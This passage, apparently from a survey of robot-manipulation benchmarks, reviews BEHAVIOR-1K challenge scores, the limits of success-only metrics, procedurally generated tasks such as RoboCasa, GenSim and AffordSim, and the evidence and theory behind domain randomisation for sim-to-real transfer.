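BEHAVIOR-1K combines more of these features than RLBench or CALVIN. It has 1,000 household activities set in simulated houses, and its simulator supports liquids, deformable objects and changes of state such as cooking. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) used 100 of the activities and supplied 20,000 human demonstrations, totalling about 1,950 hours. A robot with a wheeled base and two arms has to move between rooms, find objects, and open, pour, wipe or slice things. The tasks take place in only seven houses but are far longer than those in RLBench or CALVIN. The average demonstration lasts just under six minutes, and the policy gets 1.5 times the average human time for each task.

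*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) explains that each task has a list of conditions that must hold for the goal to be met. Each episode's score is the fraction of these conditions it meets, and the average is called the Q-score. The organisers also report the share of episodes completed in full.

The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge had a Q-score of 0.260 and completed 12.4% of the private test episodes. The 2026 winner, The North Star, scored 0.683 and completed 48.2%, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The same team had come fourth in 2025 with a Q-score of 0.120 (BEHAVIOR Challenge, *Challenge Leaderboard*, 2025). The two contests had different tasks and time limits, but easier tasks do not explain the improvement. On the 50 tasks common to both years, the 2026 runner-up, He and colleagues' system,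 scored 0.588 on the public test episodes, compared with 0.261 for the 2025 winner, and had less time per task.

Even so, the best system left more than half of the episodes unfinished. Part of the problem is inconsistency. When He and colleagues kept the best result that any version of their system had achieved in each episode, the share completed rose from about 41% to 79.5%. They call this an optimistic upper bound, but it shows that for most episodes, at least one version had succeeded.

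Scores on public episodes can also be higher than scores on private ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that its full system, A²-MEAS, completed 45.4% of the public episodes and succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks. The official entry with the same method name completed 32.0% of the private episodes. The developers may have tuned the system to the public episodes, or the two results may come from different versions.

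Memory also matters in these tasks. The 2025 winners, the Robot Learning Collective, noted that many states look alike, so a policy needs some record of what it has done or which stage it has reached. They added that the training data contained no demonstrations of recovery.

General-purpose agents do well on some of the tasks. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the robot in 14 tasks, where it had a Q-score of 0.639, against 0.108 for their learned policy. They had picked those tasks because the agent did better on them in trials, so the gap would be smaller on a typical task. Such agents also need a lot of computation and time. He and colleagues describe another GPT-6 Astra system that completed 37% of the 100 tasks in one attempt each, averaging more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task.

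### What a check of the final state misses

RLBench and CALVIN record whether the robot reached the goal, and very little about how. They therefore score a near-success as a failure, and a run that reached the goal in an unacceptable way as a success.

*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) points out that a failure near the last step gets the same yes-or-no score as one with hardly any progress. In CALVIN, a policy that pulls the drawer out by 9 of the required 10 centimetres scores the same as one that never touches it. ATC gives credit for completed instructions but not for partly completed ones. The Q-score reduces this problem for long tasks, and the challenge's organisers prefer it to the success rate because it separates policies more smoothly.

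Partial credit does not account for damage. *RoboPRO* (2026) tested three policies with and without clutter. Clutter reduced their success rates by 9 to 13 percentage points and raised the rate of collisions with other objects from 0.03 to between 0.27 and 0.37. Success rates alone would show a moderate loss of skill but not the roughly tenfold increase in collisions.

People who watch the episodes find similar problems. Annotators for *SafeCasa* (2026) labelled 520 attempts at pick-and-place tasks. The simulator counted 399 as successes, but the annotators judged 41 of those unsafe, about one in ten. In some other cases, the simulator's success label did not match what the annotators saw. *SafeStage* (2026), which sets explicit safety requirements, found that policies completed the task but broke at least one requirement in 23.9% of all episodes. Policies often moved an object without first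 dealing with anything stacked on it or otherwise supported by it. Telling the policies to be careful helped only a little.

A final-state check can also accept the wrong kind of action. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks often report success rates above 95% for grasping an object. When its test required the gripper to hold the correct part, the best policy succeeded 80% of the time. This requirement matters for objects like knives, where holding the handle is different from holding the blade. Some goals can't be checked from the positions of objects. Gao and colleagues give the example of washing a cup, where the right movements do not prove that the cup is clean.

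Some recent benchmarks measure more than success. *RoboEval* (2025) also scores two-handed tasks on collisions, slips, jerkiness and path length. In its box-packing task, the policy with the highest success rate did not have the smoothest or shortest movements. *OopsieVerse* (2026) adds mechanical, liquid and heat damage to tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K and another kitchen benchmark, RoboCasa. Most of its tasks can be done in an easy way that risks breaking something or a safer way that takes more care. These measures need extra code for each task and access to the simulator's internal state, which helps to explain why a simple success check remains standard. Force readings are also less reliable when the simulator models contact poorly.

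### The case for short, simple tasks

Simple tasks have advantages. James and colleagues deliberately gave RLBench a range of difficulty, so that new methods could start with reaching for a target while established ones attempted longer tasks. CALVIN similarly used plain blocks to suit the methods of the time. Both suites were still difficult when they appeared, and early policies rarely finished a CALVIN task chain or inserted an RLBench peg.

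Short tasks also make failures easier to explain. If a robot fails to cook a meal, the cause might be its planning, its memory, its grip or a door it left half open 10 steps earlier. VLABench's long tasks, for example, could not separate poor reasoning from clumsy movement. Long tests also take more simulated time. The 2,000 private episodes in the 2026 BEHAVIOR test could take up to about 290 hours, compared with at most 17 for CALVIN's 1,000 chains.

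This defence is strongest for the skills that the two suites contain, and policies now score close to the maximum on many of those. Block-pushing episodes cannot isolate a failure of memory or two-handed coordination, however many are run. But a test of these abilities can still be short. On RuleSafe's three-step rule, π0 scored 80% with a coded history and 30% without one. Short tests can also be drawn from long tasks. He and colleagues describe two benchmarks, Behavior-Skill and ManiUnit, that start the robot partway through a household task so that researchers can test a single skill without running the earlier steps.

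## Why can hand-written scenes not supply enough variety, and does generating them help?

Someone has to build every difficulty that a benchmark tests, and this work limits variety more than the simulator does. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to automate much of it with programs that assemble kitchens, generate objects, propose tasks or write task code.

### What one new task requires

Someone has to supply at least eight things before a policy can try to put a mug in a drawer in simulation. The table shows what happens to each when a wide, low mug replaces a tall, narrow one.

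| Part of the task | What someone makes | After the change of mug |
|---|---|---|
| 3D model | The visible surface and its textures | Needs a new model |
| Collision shape | Simple solids that the physics engine uses to compute contact | Needs rebuilding |
| Mass, balance and friction | Numbers for each body | Mass and balance need new values |
| Joints | The drawer's sliding direction and limits | Still work |
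| Starting position | A point or an area on the counter | A fixed height may leave the mug floating or sunk into the counter |
| Waypoints | Gripper poses for the approach, grasp and release | The fingers may miss the mug or hit its rim |
| Success code | A rule such as "the mug's centre is inside the drawer" | Still runs, but its distances may no longer fit |
| Instructions | A few ways of wording the request | Still correct |

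Moving the original mug costs an RLBench author nothing, but replacing it affects most of the list.

A 3D model needs further work before a robot can handle it in simulation. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes seven stages of preparation, which include correcting the model's scale, marking parts such as handles, building collision shapes and estimating mass. Collision shapes for hollow objects are a typical difficulty. A convex hull, the shape that tight wrapping would take around an object, is quick to compute, but it closes the top of a mug, so a spoon can't go in. The company's pipeline splits such objects into several solids instead. A final test in the simulator grasps, carries and releases each object, and those that fail go back for repair.

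Grasp poses are especially hard to reuse. *AffordSim* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hanging a mug on a rack. The gripper has to hold the mug by its body because the handle goes on the hook, so even a very stable grip on the handle makes hanging the mug impossible. A benchmark that relies on hand-annotated grasps needs new annotations for each new object and each new task.

Papers rarely report how long it takes to build simulated tasks. James and colleagues wrote only that their tools let them make a broad range of tasks "in a short amount of time". In *RoboSimStudio*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, a phone video of a two-armed robot wiping a marker line off a bar with a sponge. Each agent built a simulation of the task in about an hour, and one built and verified its version in 56 minutes. This was a pilot study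 of a single task, so it is weak evidence about the average time.

Demonstrations can take far longer to produce than scenes. Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) recorded 612 hours of people steering a simulated robot for their kitchen benchmark, *RoboCasa365*. The work must have taken longer than that, because the figure counts only the length of the recordings.

### Counting the possible scenes

Suppose that eight features of the mug scene can vary independently: the mug's shape, position and colour, the drawer's position, the lighting, the camera angle, the counter's texture and the clutter around the mug. With ten possible values each, they give 100 million different scenes. By comparison, the usual RLBench test has 25 episodes per task. Running every scene is impractical even in simulation. *RoboCasa* (Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that its kitchen simulator takes an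 average of 9.5 seconds to reset, so loading them all one after another would take about 30 years.

A policy may not need to see every combination, however. If it can handle blue mugs and can handle dim kitchens, it may well handle a blue mug in a dim kitchen. Stated exactly, the assumption is that each feature affects success separately:

success rate = b × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₈,

where b is the success rate in a standard scene and rᵢ is the share of that success which remains after a change to feature i. A tester could then run the standard scene and change one feature at a time. With nine alternative values for each of eight features, that makes 1 + 8 × 9 = 73 kinds of scene instead of 100 million.

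RoboCasa365 gives this argument some support. Nasiriany and colleagues trained policies on data from 5, 25 or 2,500 simulated kitchens and tested them in ten others, where success rates were 29.6%, 39.6% and 44.7% respectively. Going from 5 kitchens to 25 added ten percentage points, while going from 25 to 2,500 added only five. With 30 episodes for each of 17 tasks, the margin of error on that last difference would be about six points, so it could be chance. After extra training on 50 demonstrations per task from the test kitchens, the rates were 53.3%, 56.7% and 62.4%, so greater variety still seemed to help.

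The assumption that scene features affect success separately often fails in manipulation. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in the standard scene, 81% with a tall cereal box near the mug, and 81% with a lower camera. If the effects were separate, it should succeed about 73% of the time with both changes. But if the box hides the mug only when the camera is low, the real figure could be close to zero. Similarly, an arm may be able to reach a distant drawer or work around an open cupboard door, but not both at once. Collisions also depend on combinations, such as a long-handled pan and a narrow drawer.

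To find interactions between two features, a test has to include every pair of values. With eight features of ten values each, any two features have 100 combinations of values, and a scene shows only one of them, so a test needs at least 100 scenes. With 25 random scenes, the chance of missing a given combination is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. Interactions among three features need at least 1,000 scenes. These numbers are manageable in simulation, but they apply to each task separately.

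### Settings and structure

The count so far covers only features and possible values that someone has already listed. These features are settings that the author leaves for the program to fill in, and changing them usually doesn't change the plan for the task. The author fixes the structure, meaning which parts exist, how they connect, and the order in which the steps must happen.

Randomising a scene's settings, the usual way to add variety, cannot change its structure. It can vary a drawer's colour, height and stiffness, but it cannot turn an ordinary drawer into one that springs open when pushed or one behind a cupboard door. Each of those needs new joints or new waypoints, and perhaps a new success rule.

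RoboCasa's developers used an image generator to make 100 textures each for walls, floors, counters and cabinet panels. Those 400 images can be combined in 100 million ways, the same number as in the mug example, but none of these combinations changes what the arm has to do.

RuleSafe, the benchmark of lockable safes, instead varies structure through unlocking rules that change which parts the robot must move and in what order. One rule might require the rotations of a knob and a handle to add up to a target number. Wang and colleagues had a language model write most of these rules. For each one, the model also wrote a short program, based on a hand-written template, that determines whether the lock opens. People still had to mark contact points and directions of movement on the safes' joints and for each type of hand movement.

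In X2Real, a task file is a graph whose nodes are subtasks and whose arrows fix their order. A person or a coding agent can add or reorder steps by editing text, and a checker rejects many invalid files before the simulator starts. Scene files place a mug by naming a surface and an area, such as part of the tabletop, so the program can work out a new position if the table or the mug changes size. These methods make new task and scene structures much easier to write, provided that the necessary objects and success rules exist.

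### RoboCasa: kitchens and demonstrations from parts

RoboCasa has 10 kitchen floor plans and 12 styles, designed using home-design and architecture magazines as a guide. Each style sets the textures, appliances, cabinet panels and handles. Any style fits any floor plan, so these 22 designs produce 120 kitchens. The object library has 2,509 models in 153 categories, including 1,592 from a text-to-3D service. The researchers removed defective models from a larger set.

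RoboCasa has 100 tasks, 25 of which are built around eight basic skills, including picking and placing, turning knobs and pressing buttons. For the other 75, its developers asked GPT-4 for everyday kitchen activities and chose 20. They then prompted GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to propose tasks for each activity, specifying the objects, appliances and sequence of skills. People filtered or corrected the proposals and wrote the code. One rejected proposal had the robot press a button on the coffee machine to simulate uncorking a bottle of wine.

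RoboCasa also multiplies demonstrations, using a method called MimicGen. Four people first recorded 50 demonstrations of each of the 25 basic tasks. The program cuts each recording into segments, each tied to one object, such as reaching for and grasping the mug. In a new scene, it moves the segment along with the object, so that the gripper follows the same path relative to the mug. If G is a recorded gripper pose, O the mug's original pose and O′ its new one, the new gripper pose is

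G′ = O′ O⁻¹ G.

The program joins the segments, the simulated robot follows the resulting path, and MimicGen keeps the recording only if the success check passes. The formula accounts for the mug's position and orientation but not its shape, so a different handle may cause the grasp to fail. Discarding these failures leaves fewer examples of awkward shapes.

A single policy trained on 24 tasks with 50 human demonstrations per task had a success rate of 28.8% on objects that were not in the training data. With generated demonstrations, the rate was 26.3% for 100 per task, 35.0% for 300 and 47.6% for 3,000. Since 100 generated demonstrations gave slightly worse results than 50 human ones, the improvement came from quantity. Longer tasks remained very difficult. Policies trained on the generated data and then on 50 human demonstrations per task succeeded in 0% to 12% of episodes on five multi-step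 tasks.

RoboCasa365 expands RoboCasa to 365 tasks and 2,500 training kitchens, made by combining 50 layouts with 50 styles. The layouts copy the floor plans of real homes listed for sale in the United States. The number of appliance and fixture models rose from 20 to 456. Language models again proposed the multi-step tasks, and people wrote the code for them.

With this larger set, more generated data did not help. Nasiriany and colleagues first trained a policy on human demonstrations of 300 tasks, then adapted it with 50 demonstrations of each test task. It succeeded in 40.0% of attempts. Adding 10,000 generated demonstrations for each of 60 single-skill tasks lowered this to 35.9%. On multi-step tasks that were absent from the first stage of training, success fell from 32.3% to 22.7%. The researchers suggest that the uneven quality of the generated demonstrations contributed. The lack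 of longer tasks may also have mattered, since the generated demonstrations all showed single skills while the human demonstrations included many longer tasks.

More kinds of task seemed to help. When the first stage covered 300 tasks instead of 50, success on those same absent tasks rose from 23.8% to 32.3%. The larger set also contained six times as many demonstrations, so the gain may not be due to variety alone.

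### GenSim and RoboGen: language models that write tasks

People wrote the task code for RoboCasa, whereas *GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write it. GPT-4 expanded a set of 10 hand-written tabletop tasks for a robot with a suction gripper to 120.

The process runs as follows:

1. The model reads descriptions of existing tasks and proposes a new one, with a name, a list of objects and a summary.
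2. It retrieves the code of similar tasks and uses it as a pattern for the new task's code.
3. The program checks whether the code is valid, whether it runs, and whether a scripted robot can complete the task.
4. The model compares the task with the existing library and decides whether to add it. Later proposals can then build on it.

A person needed about 10 seconds to check each result, and more than half passed. The automatic checks could not catch every fault. In one test, the robot had to put a cylinder on a pallet and then a block on the pallet, but GPT-4's code got the order wrong. The checks also missed instructions that didn't match what the robot had to do. A policy trained on such a task learns to associate words with the wrong actions, and a policy that follows the instruction correctly may fail the test.

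*RoboGen* (2023) automates more of the process by using a language model to propose a skill, set up a scene, divide the task into steps and choose how the robot should learn each one. The model can also write the reward for reinforcement learning, so nobody has to demonstrate the skill. Li, Xu and colleagues point out that RoboGen still uses a general grasping method, which doesn't account for which part of an object the robot needs to hold for the next step. The problem of the mug and the rack would therefore remain.

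### AffordSim: generating the grasp

AffordSim is an attempt to solve this problem. An affordance, in this context, is the part of an object that a robot has to touch for the task to work. A vision-language model turns a written description into a list of objects and their spatial relations, and the program finds matching models in a library of 500. For each step, the model then asks where the robot should make contact, for example on the body of a mug. A separate network marks this region on the 3D shape. The program samples several grasps there, and a motion planner gives each one the score

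s = 1/L if the path is free of collisions, and 0 otherwise,

where L is the length of the path. The robot uses the grasp with the highest score.

Li and colleagues measured how often different methods produced a successful demonstration across AffordSim's 50 tasks, with 100 attempts per task:

| Type of task | Hand-tuned grasps | General grasping method | AffordSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stable grasp works | 100% | 67% | 98% |
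| The right part matters | 85% | 15% | 79% |
| Long or very precise | 72% | 3% | 64% |

These are success rates for collecting data, not for trained policies. They show that a program can replace most of the hand annotation with only a small drop in success. The exception was hanging tasks, which Li and colleagues use to explain why automatic methods are needed. On the two hanging tasks it tested, AffordSim reached only 25% and 30%, against 85% and 70% for hand-tuned grasps, because its network was trained on few examples of grasps that leave the handle free.

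Grasp quality also affected learning. In simulation, a policy trained on AffordSim's demonstrations averaged 33.0% on three tasks. The average was 21.3% with the general method's demonstrations and 34.0% with human-marked contact regions.

### Gains on real robots

Three of the projects tested whether their simulated data improved a policy on a real robot. All three also trained their policies on some real demonstrations.

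| Project | Comparison policy | Real success, comparison policy | Real success, with the project's simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, familiar objects | Real data only | 13.6% | 24.4% |
| RoboCasa, unfamiliar objects | Real data only | 2.6% | 9.3% |
| GenSim | Pretrained on hand-written simulated tasks | 39.2% | 62.5% |
| RoboCasa365 | Real data only | 61.8% | 79.8% |

The two RoboCasa experiments show that adding simulated data helps, but not that generated scenes are better than hand-written ones, because the comparison policy had none of the project's simulated data. The RoboCasa365 result comes from four tasks with 20 planned trials each, so its 18-point gain has a margin of error of about 14 points. The simulated data came from the 150 tasks on which policies did best in simulation, with camera views adjusted to match the real robot.

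GenSim's comparison is more relevant because both policies had trained in simulation. In 120 real trials each, the policy pretrained on 70 generated tasks succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the one pretrained on hand-written tasks. However, the gain did not grow smoothly with the number of tasks. Pretraining on 50 generated tasks gave a 46.7% success rate, only 7.5 points above the hand-written set, and 20 more tasks added 15.8 points. The choice of tasks, or chance differences between training runs, may have mattered as much as the number of tasks.

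AffordSim trained its policies without real demonstrations. The two best, both vision-language-action models, averaged 24% success over four real tasks with 10 trials each, and each hung the mug once in 10 attempts. Those trials compare types of policy, so they cannot show whether AffordSim's data work better on a real robot than hand-annotated data.

All these experiments use generated scenes for training. Using generated scenes for testing requires evidence that the tasks are valid and resemble the situations in which people want to use the robot, which better training results do not provide.

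### What generation leaves unsolved

The number of tasks can grow much faster than the number of skills. Judging by their names, 50 of RoboCasa365's 65 single-skill tasks are of three kinds: 18 move an object from one place to another, 22 open or close something, and 10 switch something on or off. Its 300 multi-step tasks combine the same eight basic skills, which creates new structure through the order of steps but adds few new kinds of physical contact. GenSim has only tabletop tasks made of simple movements such as picking, placing and pushing. In AffordSim, 20 of the 50 tasks are pick-and-place, but the rest include pouring, hanging and opening, so a generator can go beyond simple movements when its designers give it more actions.

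The object library also limits variety, because a generated task cannot run until someone has supplied the objects it needs, including any working parts. In 2024, a language model proposed a RoboCasa task that involved putting ingredients beside a blender, but the researchers rejected it because the simulator had no blender. RoboCasa365 later added 22 blender models, along with tasks such as closing the lid and turning the machine on. Adding more models of the same kinds does not remove this limit. X2Real has 12,485 rigid tabletop objects in 44 categories, while RoboCasa's much smaller library covers 153 categories.

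Generated objects may also behave implausibly. A picture or a 3D surface does not show an object's mass, so X2Real estimates it from volume and guesses the material from appearance, but a full carton and an empty one can look identical. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with the sponge task. They varied the sponge's stiffness and generated 30 layouts, and a program improved the wiping policy until it cleaned the whole mark in simulation. The policy completed the task on the real robot, but in one attempt the arm pushed aside a support that could not move in the simulation, and the sponge lost contact with the bar. None of the 30 layouts could have revealed this, because the support was fixed in all of them.

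Errors in success checks are particularly damaging when the same check is used to select demonstrations. If MimicGen counts a bad attempt as a success, it becomes training data, and the same fault can later reward the policy for copying it. Even a correct check can let bad movements through. Nasiriany and colleagues report that many of RoboCasa's "successful" generated demonstrations included jerky movements or collisions, and suggest using the simulator's records to find and remove these demonstrations.

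Automation has reduced the time needed to write a task, so checking now takes up more of the work. At GenSim's 10 seconds per task, inspecting 120 tasks would take only 20 minutes. That may be enough to notice a block placed in the wrong order, but it is unlikely to reveal a faulty success rule. Song and colleagues found one in an existing benchmark that recorded a success while the gripper was still holding the computer mouse above its stand. To find such an error, someone has to run attempts that should fail and see whether any pass.

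## What does domain randomisation cover, and what does it miss?

Domain randomisation means drawing a simulator's settings at random from ranges that somebody chose in advance. It needs no new objects, joints or success rules, so it is the easiest way to add variety to an existing scene. Researchers developed it to train robots in simulation for use in the real world, and some benchmarks now also use it in their tests.

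### The definition

Let ξ stand for all the settings that the program may change, such as the colour of a mug, the position of a lamp and the friction of a counter. A designer chooses a probability distribution p(ξ) over them, for example by making every friction value between 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the quantity that training minimises as an expected loss:

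L = E over ξ ∼ p(ξ) of [ E over x ∼ p(x | ξ) of ℓ(f(x), y) ].

Here x is an observation from a simulator with settings ξ, f(x) is the policy's output, y is the correct output, and ℓ measures the difference between the two. The program draws settings, renders the scene, compares the policy's action with the correct one, adjusts the policy and repeats.

The aim of domain randomisation is to vary simulated images so widely that real observations fall within their range. The simulated images therefore don't need to match real ones.

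Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, explain why domain randomisation can teach a policy to ignore irrelevant details. They divide a scene into relevant properties, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture, and draw the two independently. If the correct output never depends on texture, a rule based on texture cannot lower the average loss, so training favours a policy that ignores it. But this depends on the training objective. When a network learns image features by predicting later frames of a video, it keeps texture in its features because the texture is the same in the earlier and later frames and so helps the prediction. Rabinovitz and colleagues solved this by giving the earlier and later frames different textures.

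The random changes must also leave the task intact. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a red target. If the program recolours the target, the image no longer matches the goal.

Settings fall into three groups, which make different demands on a policy:

| What varies | Typical settings | What the policy has to cope with |
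|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Textures, colours, lighting | The image changes, but the right movement stays the same |
| Physics | Friction, mass, damping, motor delays | The image may stay the same while the right movement changes |
| Layout | Object positions, table height, clutter, camera position | The movement has to fit a new geometry or viewpoint |

Randomisation in training is meant to make a policy robust, while randomisation in testing determines the distribution of scenes over which the success rate is averaged. In the standard test of *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, a policy learns each task from 50 demonstrations in clean scenes and then attempts it in both clean and randomised scenes. π0's average success rate was 46.4% in clean scenes and 16.3% in randomised ones. If a policy trains on the same random ranges that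 the test uses, the test has new scenes but no new kinds of scene, and the score is much weaker evidence of robustness.

### From coloured blocks to a Rubik's cube

The best-known early experiment randomised only the images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, with a separate network for each of eight simple shapes, such as a cone or a cube. All the images of the task were simulated and did not look realistic. Each surface had a random plain colour, a gradient or a checkerboard pattern. The lights and the camera position changed from image to image, and up to ten other objects stood on the table. The average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images.

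They then removed parts of the randomisation one at a time. Without other objects in the training scenes, the error on real cluttered images rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. With a fixed camera in training, the error for an object on its own rose from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres. Accuracy also dropped substantially when the training images contained fewer than 1,000 different textures.

A real robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in clutter in 38 of 40 attempts. The networks only located the object, and standard planning software computed the movement, so the result is strong evidence for randomising appearance but doesn't test friction, force or recovery from a slip. Tobin and colleagues left contact-heavy tasks to future work.

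Other researchers soon randomised physics too. He and Xu's survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that Peng and colleagues varied mass, friction, damping and delays in 2018, and that their policy then pushed objects on a real robot without further training.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) applied the idea to a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, they trained the policy entirely in simulation with automatic domain randomisation, which automatically widens the randomisation ranges as the policy improves. The simulated hands and cubes become steadily harder to handle, and nobody has to guess the right ranges at the start. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only had to carry out the turns. The policy also had a memory of the episode so far, and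 the researchers found clear signs that it kept adapting while it ran, after training had ended.

Even with randomised parameters, the simulation needed an accurate model. In the original simulation, the last two joints of each finger moved by roughly the same amount, but on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. Akkaya and colleagues added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger except the thumb, and fitted the model to recorded movements. They report that this improved performance significantly.

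He and Xu describe several later developments. SimOpt adjusts the randomisation ranges until simulated movements match recorded real ones. Rapid motor adaptation trains a policy to infer the physics from its recent movements, and a real four-legged robot using it adapted within a fraction of a second. DrEureka uses a language model to write both the reward and the ranges, and it performed as well as set-ups designed by people.

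### Why memory matters

It is not obvious that training in many inaccurate simulators should prepare a policy for the real world. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove that it can in an idealised case. They treat the simulator as a family of M environments with the same states and actions but different physics. One of them behaves exactly like the real world, but nobody knows which. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks one at random without revealing the choice. Training finds the policy with the highest average reward across the family. The loss on the real robot is

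Gap(π) = V* − V^π,

where V* is the total reward that the best possible policy would earn in the real environment, and V^π is what the trained policy earns there.

Suppose a robot has to slide a mug 20 centimetres to a mark on a table whose friction coefficient is either 0.2 or 0.4. A mug that leaves the gripper at speed v slides v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration, so the right speed is 0.89 metres per second on the smoother table and 1.25 on the rougher one. If the policy has a single push and cannot tell the tables apart, a speed of 0.97 gives the smallest average squared error in distance. The mug then slides 24 centimetres on the smoother table and 12 on the rougher one, so the policy that does best on average misses the mark on both.

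A second push helps if the policy remembers the first. Suppose the first push starts the mug at 0.89 metres per second and it stops after 10 centimetres, 10 centimetres short of the mark. The table must be the rougher one, so another push at 0.89 covers the remaining distance. If mugs can start at any distance, the image of the mug 10 centimetres from the mark looks the same on both tables. A policy that uses only this image can't determine whether the right speed is 0.63, for the smoother table, or 0.89, for the rougher one.

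The proof by Chen and colleagues uses the same idea. If a policy that first tests its surroundings and then acts accordingly loses at most C in each of the M environments in the family, then the policy that training finds, which has the lowest average loss, also loses at most C on average. Its losses across the M environments therefore add up to at most MC. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in the real environment, which is one of the M, is also at most MC.

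For episodes of H steps, they obtain the bound

Gap = O(D √(M³ H log(MH))),

where D limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The bound grows roughly with the square root of H, while the total reward can grow in proportion to H. Making an episode four times as long therefore only about doubles the bound, and the loss allowed per step roughly halves. If some action has a detectably different outcome in any two of the environments, the policy can identify its surroundings quickly, and the bound grows only with powers of the logarithm of H.

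These results need conditions that real manipulation can easily break:

- The real world has to be a member of the family.
- The robot must be able to undo its mistakes, because D has to be finite. A mug that slides off the table and breaks cannot return to its starting position. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to H.
- If the settings vary continuously, environments close to the real one must give the policy similar rewards, and the random draws must sometimes land close to it.
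- The policy needs a memory, since without one it cannot work out which environment it is in.

Chen and colleagues also assume that training finds the best possible policy, which no actual training run guarantees.

### RoboTwin 2.0 and tests on real robots

RoboTwin 2.0 makes the strongest recent case for randomisation. Its library has 731 objects in 147 categories, and its program varies the clutter on the table, background textures, lighting, table height (by up to three centimetres) and the wording of the instruction. It does not vary mass or friction. An image generator produced 20,000 textures, and people kept 11,000 of them. When the program adds clutter, it leaves out objects that resemble the target to avoid confusing the policy.

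Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training a VLA called RDT for four tasks on a real two-armed robot: stacking bowls, handing over a block, picking up a bottle and pressing a bell. The first version learned from 10 real demonstrations at a tidy table, the second from the same 10 plus 1,000 randomised simulated demonstrations, and the third from only the simulated ones. The table gives the average success rates over the four tasks.

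| Real test scene | 10 real demonstrations | 10 real and 1,000 simulated | 1,000 simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar background, tidy | 29.5% | 43.0% | Not applicable |
| Familiar background, cluttered | 14.0% | 41.5% | Not applicable |
| New background, tidy | 15.5% | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| New background, cluttered | 9.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% |

The simulated demonstrations helped most where the real ones were least suitable. The paper's headline 367% improvement comes from the last row, where success rose from 9% to 42%. Across all four kinds of scene, success rose from 17.0% to 41.4%.

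Chen and colleagues do not state how many trials they ran, but every success rate for a single task and scene is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 trials each. If so, each average in the table comes from 200 trials, and the 33-point gain in the last row has a 95% margin of error of about eight points. Results for single tasks are much less certain. Adding simulated data lowered the success rate in two of the 16 combinations of task and scene. One was bell-pressing at a tidy table with a familiar background, where the rate fell from 36% to 24%, a difference that could be due to chance with 50 trials each.

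The real-robot comparison cannot separate the effect of randomisation from the effect of having 1,000 more demonstrations, but a separate experiment in simulation did. Chen and colleagues pretrained two VLAs, RDT and π0, on 9,600 simulated demonstrations from 32 tasks, either all clean or all randomised, and then trained them on clean demonstrations of new tasks. In randomised test scenes, RDT averaged 24.8% after randomised pretraining and 14.6% after clean pretraining, while π0 averaged 29.1% and 24.9%, respectively.

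Jin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real robots. They trained versions of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT on 100 simulated demonstrations per task from RoboTwin 2.0, without any real training data, changing only which simulation settings varied. They tested each version in 1,560 trials across five tasks on a real two-armed robot, in scenes with different backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects.

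| Settings randomised in training | Average real success over five tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Clutter | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

With the same number of demonstrations, randomisation raised the average success rate about fivefold. The two most useful settings made small changes to the geometry, moving the table by at most three centimetres and the camera by at most one. Jin and colleagues suggest that these changes strengthen the link between the policy's visual input and its movements. Redrawing the camera position at every frame, instead of once per episode, raised the average success rate for camera randomisation from 20.8% to 26.7%.

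The same experiments also point to other ways of improving transfer. Jin and colleagues found that more realistic rendering improved real success, with little further gain beyond medium quality, although Mozifian and colleagues argue that random changes need not look realistic. Reinforcement learning helped even more. Practising by trial and error in clean simulated scenes raised the policy's success from 5.6% to 33.4%, and practising in randomised scenes raised it to 42.8%.

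### What the random draws leave out

A policy may still fail when real conditions fall outside the ranges randomised in training. RoboTwin 2.0 varies table height by only three centimetres, but a kitchen counter is typically about 15 centimetres higher than a dining table. Leaving a feature out of training can also cause failures. In the experiment by Tobin and colleagues, training without clutter led to errors of more than seven centimetres in cluttered real scenes.

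Widening every range can also reduce real-world performance. When settings vary continuously, the bound on this loss by Chen, Hu and colleagues is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. Suppose the real friction coefficient is 0.5 and anything within 0.05 counts as close. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, half of the draws are close. If it is 0.1 to 1.1, only a tenth are, and the bound is about five times as large. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, but it makes sense that it would grow with the range, since a policy that trains mostly on unlikely surfaces gets less practice on likely ones.

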